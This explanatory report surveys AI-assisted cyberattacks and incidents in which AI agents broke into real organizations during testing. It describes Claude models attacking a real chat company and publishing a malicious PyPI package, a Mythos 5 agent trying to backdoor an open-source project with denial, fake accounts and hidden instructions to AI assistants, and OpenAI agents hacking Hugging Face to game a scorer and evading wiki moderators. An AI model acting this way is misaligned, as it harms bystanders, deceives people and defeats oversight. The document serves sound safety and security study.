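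In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu infers AI's part in this mainly from timing. On September 13, the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, and changed one part of it 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker had rewritten the whole command for a different tool. Over nine such retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however much of the command had changed. Starting a new task took several minutes. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction, so Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks while a language model handled the retries. The commands also contained mistakes about the backup software that are typical of a model working from memory.

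Bitdefender had no access to the attackers' computer, so it can't say which model they used or whether a person was copying commands from a chatbot by hand. Even without AI, a skilled person with several scripts ready might switch tools within a minute. The case is therefore strong evidence of harm to an ordinary public service, but weaker evidence about AI's role in the attack.

Another ransomware operation provides more direct evidence that criminals divide the work this way. The security company Sophos recovered files from a group that uses the Aur0ra ransomware, including its instructions to its AI agents. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports that people broke into each network and gave the agents logins, targets and goals. The agents mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved to other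 machines with little supervision. One operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try quieter methods. People then deployed the ransomware themselves. The agents gained control of the central account system in some networks, and the group later listed three of those victims on its website for stolen data.

### Hospitals, water systems and government agencies

Reports also describe attacks on more critical organizations, but with much less detail about AI's part in them. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that turns a person's instructions into tasks for several AI agents. Its developer meant it for testing security, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals had been using it since at least August. In some attacks, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access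 in under three hours. Attackers in one campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI included healthcare and government among the sectors under attack, but did not name any hospital or government department breached with ARTEX.

According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, US officials also told The New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX to break into US government systems, including sensitive networks that the FBI and CIA use. It was not clear how serious the breaches were. ARTEX typically tries known flaws that a system's owner has not fixed, so even these agencies may have been vulnerable to fairly ordinary attacks.

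Hackers have caused physical disruption at water utilities, although the evidence that AI contributed is incomplete. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that attackers targeted industrial controllers that the utilities had left connected to the internet. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) reports that US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-written exploit script against a type of device that was key to these attacks. The warning does not establish that the attackers already had the script in July. An industrial security specialist told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain such devices or study their manuals first, and other experts said that AI had reduced the time and expertise required.

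One of the largest thefts from a government body in Anthropic's September 2026 account took place in North Africa. A Russian spying group used stolen login details to break into a government technology authority and took over its central account server. The group copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It also had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite the software until they couldn't. Irregular's tests had found almost no recent improvement in how well models avoid detection during an attack, but this group could do much of that work in advance, when failed attempts had no consequences.

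### If the victims had banned AI

Investigators did not report that attackers got in through a victim's AI tool in any of the five main cases. Their accounts vary in how much detail they give about the break-ins.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | What people still did | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | A flaw in an outside-facing system, in Anthropic's example | Chose targets, approved exploits and thefts | A handful of break-ins, with data stolen |
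| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Commonly used passwords | Ran the tools and chose which victims to pursue | Over 600 devices entered, some full password databases copied |
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Not stated | Directed the AI | Office network breached, control systems not reached |
| Thailand's Finance Ministry, 2026 | Unknown | Chose the target and set up the agent | Several systems entered, no theft found |
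| British schools, 2026 | Unknown | Probably chose each task | 37 machines encrypted, financial files stolen |

A ban on AI would not have protected the firewalls' owners, because the attacker only needed an exposed login page and a weak password. It would probably have made no difference in the 2025 campaign either, if the other break-ins resembled Anthropic's example.

It is less certain whether the victims' own use of AI helped the attackers in the cases of the Thai ministry and the schools. An employee might have pasted a password into a chatbot, and the attackers might have obtained it from there. No investigator suggests this, but they can't rule it out without knowing how the attackers got in. They may also not have asked what AI tools the victims used. The later stages are clearer, because they involved stolen administrator passwords, old software and standard Windows tools, none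 of which depends on the victim using AI.

In other attacks, the criminal got in through the victim's own AI. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read. The system followed them and handed over the keys it held, which are codes that let a program use a paid AI service. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A ban on using AI would have blocked this method, but a company that sells AI could hardly adopt one.

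Stolen keys to AI accounts can also harm organizations that have nothing to do with AI. Members of a criminal group called ShinyHunters stole keys from several victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks. The owners of the keys paid for the attacks, and the activity appeared under their names. A company that is careless with its AI accounts therefore helps criminals attack people who may not use AI, an externality like those in software security. Attackers can also harm organizations through their suppliers. One ShinyHunters member broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, whose own policies on AI could not have prevented the theft.

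The results might have differed more if the attackers had not had AI. The Monterrey attacker might never have noticed the route to the water controls, and the FortiGate attacker would probably have reached fewer networks. The school attackers did nothing that a competent criminal couldn't have done by hand, so AI may only have saved them time.

### What investigators can see

AI developers can see what people ask their own models to do, but not what an attacker does with another developer's models. The Aur0ra group, for example, began almost entirely with Anthropic's models and later added others. Anthropic would see even less of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A company like Bitdefender can examine the victim's machines but has to guess what happened on the attacker's.

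Researchers learned the most about attacks in which the attackers made mistakes. AWS, Trend Micro, and Hunt.io and Diachenko found files that attackers had left on open servers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned how another attack with Hermes worked because the agent itself had started a file server that exposed its folder.

Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented among those discovered. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 careful and 100 careless attackers use AI, and that investigators discover 1% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. They would find one careful attacker and 20 careless ones, and might conclude that criminals who use AI are nearly always clumsy. The failures that AWS recorded against well-secured networks may be weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the same models.

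Other biases can make the danger look greater. Companies choose which attacks to publicize, and Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are its most notable and novel, not typical ones. A broader analysis by Anthropic covered 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this still included only the people it had caught. Many of the other investigators sell security products, and an attack involving AI attracts more attention than one involving a stolen password.

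Separate accounts sometimes describe the same attack. Trend Micro and Dragos both investigated the Mexican campaign after Gambit Security had described it. Gambit and CloudSEK also published separate analyses of Aur0ra, apparently based on the same open folder.

An attacker's own records can also be wrong. Amazon's decoy systems captured the activity of ARTEX agents in October and early November 2026, but Amazon could not verify the successes the agents reported on other people's systems. In the 2025 campaign, Claude had already reported passwords that did not work. Investigators therefore can't treat an agent's record of a break-in as proof unless they find traces on the victim's machines.

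## Break-ins by Claude and other models during testing

AI developers' records of their own tests include every command a model ran and the reasoning it wrote, which makes them much more complete than the records investigators have of criminal attacks. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. It found that Claude had broken into real organizations that nobody had told it to attack.

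### Three victims in Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude got into the systems of three outside organizations.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also didn't say which machines Claude was allowed to attack. The models had received their usual safety training, but Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring that normally block hacking.

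Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, which had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. A real company had almost the same name and a working website. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then found the real company and attacked it instead. It downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

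The second case involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI, a public registry where programmers share packages of Python code. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. Mythos 5 found that it could publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, so it looked for a phone number it could use to get one. After failing to find money to pay for the number, it eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

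The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic now thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed environments to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its login details to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database. Mythos 5 had never come across this company when it published the package.

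In the third case, an unreleased research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 targets for a replacement and assumed some of the machines it found belonged to other contestants. It then broke into one company's web application, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognized the company's name, concluded that the company was not part of the exercise, and stopped.

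### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate understates how often the model broke into a real organization when it had the opportunity, if, as is probable, most runs never gave it both an open internet connection and a reason to leave its assigned target. As a hypothetical example, if only 60 runs gave it both, it broke in during 10% of them, but if 6,000 did, the rate was 0.1%. The actual number of such runs can't be determined from Anthropic's total.

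In four of the six runs, Claude was doing the same exercise and broke into the same company, so the six break-ins came from three separate situations. The review counted only runs in which Claude got in, although a failed attack on a real company would also be misbehavior.

The count was also incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also reached an outsider's machine, where it used a password from a file to become administrator, changed settings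 and read one person's private information.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's work as a whole, but the search didn't measure how often a model will attack a real organization when a test leads it to one.

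### Weak passwords and unlucky names

Across the three break-ins in the July review, Claude used weak passwords, parts of websites that required no login, and a page for programmers that displayed passwords to anyone who opened it. It also used SQL injection, an old technique in which the attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. None of the break-ins required the skill at finding hidden flaws that Mythos is known for. An organization can have these problems, and fix them, without using AI.

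The victims had no part in the tests, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them used AI. Anthropic had reached two of the three by the time it published its July account, and neither had noticed the break-in. Many small organizations would probably have missed it too, since the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and caused little visible disruption.

An agent looking for a shortcut may break into an organization that holds something useful, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, but these cases suggest that chance also matters. The chat company was hit because of its name, and the research model's victim because its machines were near the one that shut down. Exercise designers like realistic details, so a fictional hospital or waterworks could easily share its name with a real one that holds nothing of use to the agent. The danger to any particular hospital is still small. Anthropic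 found four incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts, whereas the criminal who guessed firewall passwords in early 2026 got into more than 600 devices in about five weeks.

### What the models did when a target looked real

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real almost as soon as it found the website. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the site was reachable, and it kept attacking. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, the model admitted every time that it had no authorization.

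Before publishing anything, Mythos 5 considered that PyPI might be real. It wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the machines was 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. When scanners started installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

The research model spent much longer on the question and tested whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It had taken more than 450 further actions against its neighbors' machines by the time it recognized the company and stopped.

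In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. Its September analysis makes this less convincing. When researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the research model had recognized the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each group of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

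Researchers also edited the transcripts before replaying them, to find out what would make each model stop.

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates | Little change in what it did |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
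| Mythos 5 | A reminder to attack only the named targets, just before its next action | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Little change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Actions against the company fell from 69% to 23% of replays, and nearly all of those only read information |
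| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning accepting that the situation was real | It stopped every time |

The result for Opus 4.7 is relevant to potential victims because any organization can put a notice on its login page. An agent that has accidentally left its test environment might heed the notice, although a criminal would ignore it. A notice is still a poor substitute for a good password, and evidence from another test suggests that warnings have much less effect on Mythos 5.

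### The UK institute's test

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they did not have to escape from anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

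One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the worst behavior. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a developer's software project whose name matched a keyword. This led it to a second developer, whose email address used a domain that also appeared on the agent's machine. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, because it mistakenly believed an automatic update would carry the code into the practice network.

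The agent hid the code in a proposed change that also fixed a real bug. When a bystander warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the code and erased the earlier version from the project's visible history. From a second account, it posed as a user of the software and said it had checked the change and found nothing wrong. It also sent files and messages to the developers under false names. The effort lasted 34 hours, and the maintainer refused the change.

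If the maintainer had accepted the malicious change, the code could have reached anyone who later downloaded the program's installer, whether or not they used AI. The agent also hid instructions in a GitHub comment, where AI coding assistants would read them but people would not normally see them. A project without such assistants would have been safe from that trick, but it would still have had to catch the malicious change.

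By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) included unauthorized actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come closer than Anthropic's to measuring how often agents take such actions, because every agent had internet access. But The Hacker News warns against comparing the two models, since AISI has not established that it tested them under the same conditions. The runs also influenced each other, as one agent left its account details in public for other agents, and some of them found and used the accounts.

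Several runs involved much less serious behavior than the attack on the software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in four runs, Mythos 5 used public services to make its hacking tools reachable from the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks this encouraged the agents to break the rules, but it saw similar behavior when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

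In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary to keep it from getting too long. AISI edited Mythos 5's summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked whether attacking would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, then attacked anyway. It usually justified the attack by saying that the target was simulated.

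This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. The warning's position may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model read, while AISI put its warning in a summary of past work. Anthropic also found that reminders lost much of their effect after a few more actions. If position does matter, a warning at the start of a long task would be weak protection for outsiders.

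Other models were less likely to attack in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. However, some other models did carry out similar attacks in AISI's simulated tests.

### Trespassing outside hacking exercises

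On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers milder cases, including some in which the task apparently had nothing to do with hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a university's public data analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used the flaw to run its own commands there, and finished the calculation.

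In another test, Mythos 5 took access tokens (codes that let a program use a service) from a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to get data the government normally charges for. Outside of testing, while working for an Anthropic researcher, it did something similar with a state agency's dashboard. The university and the agencies had put ordinary services online for the public, and Claude treated their restrictions as obstacles to get around.

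The best-known case, which was not a break-in, occurred on July 18, while Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the form for tips, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive the police.

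The police said that their system had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had gained access to police systems. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police in the week of October 9, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers all these cases far less serious than the earlier break-ins, which is reasonable given how little harm they did. But they weaken its September view that such behavior was unlikely when nobody had told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. As in the hacking exercises, the model at the university found and exploited a flaw in someone else's server to complete its task, which in this case was only a calculation.

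Other developers have reported incidents too. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Kumari connects the case with Meta's Muse Spark. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. The Indian Express lists Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among developers that have disclosed unwanted behavior by their agents. The list covers more than hacking, so Google's inclusion doesn't show that a Google model broke into anything.

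### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. An operational failure is a mistake by the people running the test, such as leaving an internet connection open. Misalignment means the model acts against what its developer or user intends. Anthropic pointed out that it had told Claude it had no internet access and asked it to hack something, so Claude arguably had good reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise. The models had used an open connection rather than breaking out, and the newest one had stopped when it recognized a real target.

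Anthropic changed its position within six weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. On September 9, Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now described the first fault as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the second as recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

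The main evidence for biased reasoning is that fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the results from the PyPI incident very differently than the original model had. Researchers showed the copies these results one at a time and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of them likely to be real, while the original model had clearly identified such results as real about 1% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question and the original model was busy with its task. But in 72% of cases, the original model did take a position, describing what it saw as part of the simulation.

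Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible real-world harm when researchers told it that its reply was a private note that the test's operators would not read. It did so 27% of the time, compared with 13% in reply to an ordinary question. Anthropic also found weak signs of unexpressed doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers the methods it used too unreliable to be conclusive.

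The July explanation, a false belief about the internet, can't account for why Opus 4.7 continued, because the model had correctly identified the company as real. Its mistake was about permission, and it hardly ever checked whether it had any.

The case for an operational failure is still strong in one respect, because none of Anthropic's four break-ins could have happened if the test environments had been closed, as everyone involved thought they were. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at different organizations had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. Willison found the attacks in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and removed the filters against hacking.

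Poor test design also pushed some models towards targets outside the test. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit an exercise it could not finish. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a way to end the task without penalty, the model always ended it soon after losing its target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution. It also wants them to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model that discovers it does have access would otherwise have no instruction against using it.

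In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributed the break-ins to the test set-up, saying that the environment had accidentally misled the model. This fairly describes how the runs began, but it leaves out how the models responded to later evidence. It also can't explain AISI's incident, in which the agent had internet access by design and one Mythos 5 agent wrote that GitHub was probably real.

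On this evidence, the break-ins required both kinds of failure. The tests left connections open, and the models used them to attack. How much each failure contributed varies between cases. The early version of Opus 4.6 looks most like a model trapped in a faulty test, whereas Mythos 5 kept going after warnings that would have stopped a responsible human tester. The models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and neither Anthropic nor AISI found that any model was pursuing an aim of its own.

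The origin of the behavior is less clear. Anthropic suspects that it comes partly from training tasks that a model can complete only by cheating, or that reward cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks from its own collection. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, behaving worse than Anthropic's released models. But when Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and the reasoning did not become more common during training.

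Newer models seem to behave better, though the improvement is uneven. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 always correctly said first that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently with a real target. Opus 5 also did worse than most other models in a replay of the research model's run, where it almost never refrained from attacking the neighboring machines.

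Most of the evidence about the four break-ins still comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge them. AISI's experiments are an independent check on Mythos 5 and support the less flattering interpretation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, has also agreed to investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the agreement initially lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees, who may share confidential information. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is part of a separate project on how the company uses AI in its research.

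### Whether the distinction matters to the victim

Whether the fault lay in the test or in the model makes little immediate difference to the organization that an agent breaks into. The chat company lost a user's account and had strangers' software reading its customers' messages, and it would have had to make the same repairs in either case.

The cause matters more to organizations that have not been attacked yet. Closing the test environments would end the danger if careless testing were the only problem, but if the model is also at fault, the same behavior could appear wherever people give it internet access and a difficult task. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But approved organizations can use Mythos 5 without those filters, so outsiders' safety depends partly on how carefully those organizations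 supervise it.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for reckless behavior. They would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated, and the monitors, like the model, treated this as true. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in Anthropic's tests.

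The distinction might also affect legal responsibility. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. What the developer knew may matter a great deal to a court deciding whether anyone intended the break-in. The distinction should matter less for compensation, because the developer and its testing partner controlled the model and the environment.

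Victims also need to find out about the break-ins. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July learned of them because Anthropic had reviewed its own records. In October, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. The requirement helps only when a company keeps the records and examines them. If someone runs an open-weight agent on their own computer and it strays into a hospital's network, the hospital will have to detect the intrusion itself.

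## Outside websites and companies reached by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in without outside help and had shut the intruders out a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's agents. In early October, OpenAI still considered the break-in the most severe unauthorized activity it had found. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and the agents got in partly through a service it runs for people who build AI. OpenAI's agents also reached organizations with much less connection to AI, including a university, several Australian government bodies and a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki. Their activity there was mostly much milder.

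### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could build exploits. During the test, agents left a restricted environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is nearly three a minute. The agents first worked from other people's systems, then entered Hugging Face's on Saturday, July 11. The company cut them off on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long this took, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for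 only about two and a half.

Hugging Face's software collects signs of unusual activity and uses a language model to pick out the important ones. The software connected the signs of this intrusion, but trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that it neither raised the alert's priority nor called the staff on duty. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on Thursday, July 16, 2026, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Staff therefore probably noticed it on the Monday and cut the agents off the same day. If so, most of the two and a half days passed before staff noticed the intruders, and stopping them took much less time.

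Two and a half days was more than enough time for the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, they went from running commands in one place to controlling machines in several parts of Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours. An alert about a Saturday intrusion is of little use if nobody sees it until Monday morning. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

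### What the agents reached and took

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the processing units that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of machines. They also collected login details for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

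Hugging Face's defenses blocked 84 attempts to access stored passwords and keys, but the agents opened one file-like object that contained 136 keys.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. That count excludes everything that belonged to Hugging Face itself, so it can make the break-in sound smaller than it was. The company found no sign that the agents had copied its databases in bulk, tampered with the models it offers to the public, or inserted anything into the software it releases.

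OpenAI's agents came fairly close to changing Hugging Face software that other organizations install. OpenAI reports that on July 13 the agents altered a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into a release. If a malicious change had been released, it could have reached people who had no part in the test.

After the agents were cut off, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen login details, hired outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

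### Why this was not an attack on a non-adopter

Hugging Face and OpenAI first thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. In their view, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

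About 700 agents took part and shared what they found on an improvised message board. The hardest 22% of the test accounted for 93% of the tasks they discussed there, and the test's designers had suspected that a few of its tasks were impossible. An outsider's risk may therefore depend on how hard the developer's tasks are, which the outsider can't know.

On either account of the motive, the agents wanted material that few organizations outside the AI industry hold. They also got in by an unusual route. Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that anyone can upload, and the agents uploaded datasets that made this service disclose secrets and run their commands. Hugging Face wrote that AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" at this point of entry. A waterworks that doesn't run such a service can't be hacked this way.

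The rest of the break-in could have happened in many other organizations. The agents began with users' login details that were already exposed on the internet. Once inside, trackr.live found, they advanced mostly by using passwords and permissions that Hugging Face had granted too freely, and they rarely needed further software flaws. Those faults are common in networks that have nothing to do with AI. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast agents might move through a county hospital's network, though it is little help in predicting whether they will seek one out.

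The agents also used other outsiders' systems to reach Hugging Face. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had left a code-running service open to the internet without a login, and the agents used it as a base. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 28 update that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services during the campaign. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read information in the other two.

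### More than 100 notices

After July, OpenAI began searching its records for other places where its agents had gone too far. By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations about the agents' activity during training and testing, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Four Australian government bodies were among them.

OpenAI has said that a notice doesn't mean the organization's systems were compromised, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thinks most of the activity was aggressive data gathering. The best-known cases vary widely.

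| Organization or site | What the agents did | Type of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Took over live systems and copied code and datasets | Break-in, helped by exposed login details |
| Modal Labs customer | Ran commands through a service with no login | Break-in |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Got into the portal in June | Break-in, according to the prime minister |
| New South Wales government website | Accessed non-public data on past bushfires | Unauthorized access |
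| FBI crime statistics | Requested public figures with other people's keys | Use of exposed keys, evasion of access limits |
| Vanderbilt University | Requested one news page tens of thousands of times | Heavy use of a public page |
| German programmers' wiki | Left about 17,000 posts | Unwanted posting |
| Chemistry wiki | Made nearly 30 edits | Unwanted posting |

The activity on the wikis, at Vanderbilt and on the FBI's site seems to have come from different agents than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. According to researchers in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), these agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to escape from anything. As with the milder incidents at Anthropic, nobody had to ask for hacking, and some of the agents' tasks were ordinary questions about public data. For example, agents exchanged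 more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

### Government data in Australia and the United States

The most serious cases outside the AI industry were in Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had hacked the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. In New South Wales, the agents obtained historical bushfire data that the state had not made public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites The Guardian, the New South Wales website was the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had given notice about since September.

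Both cases fit the hacking objection better than Hugging Face does. The websites were for publishing or storing statistics, and neither report traces the access to an AI tool on the government's side, though a government may use AI in many other places. Stamos's description doesn't fit these cases very well. The agent in New South Wales may have been gathering data, but the state had kept that data from the public, and nobody had given the agent access to it.

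The agents obtained nothing secret from the FBI, and the researchers who followed them stressed that they "did not hack a private FBI database". The bureau publishes crime figures through a website that requires each program to use an access key. Agents searched the web for keys that people had carelessly left public and used them to get past restrictions on automated requests. Kenneth DeGraff, one of the researchers, found that one key had come from an obscure page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

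The people whose keys the agents used were arguably worse off than the FBI, because the requests appeared under their names. The agents also requested one news page at Vanderbilt tens of thousands of times, and those requests copied their FBI queries and one user's key into a log that the university publishes. Anyone who read the log could then have used the key.

### The two wikis

DSEwiki, a German site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it to communicate with each other. Fortune (2026) reports that when the moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent put a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

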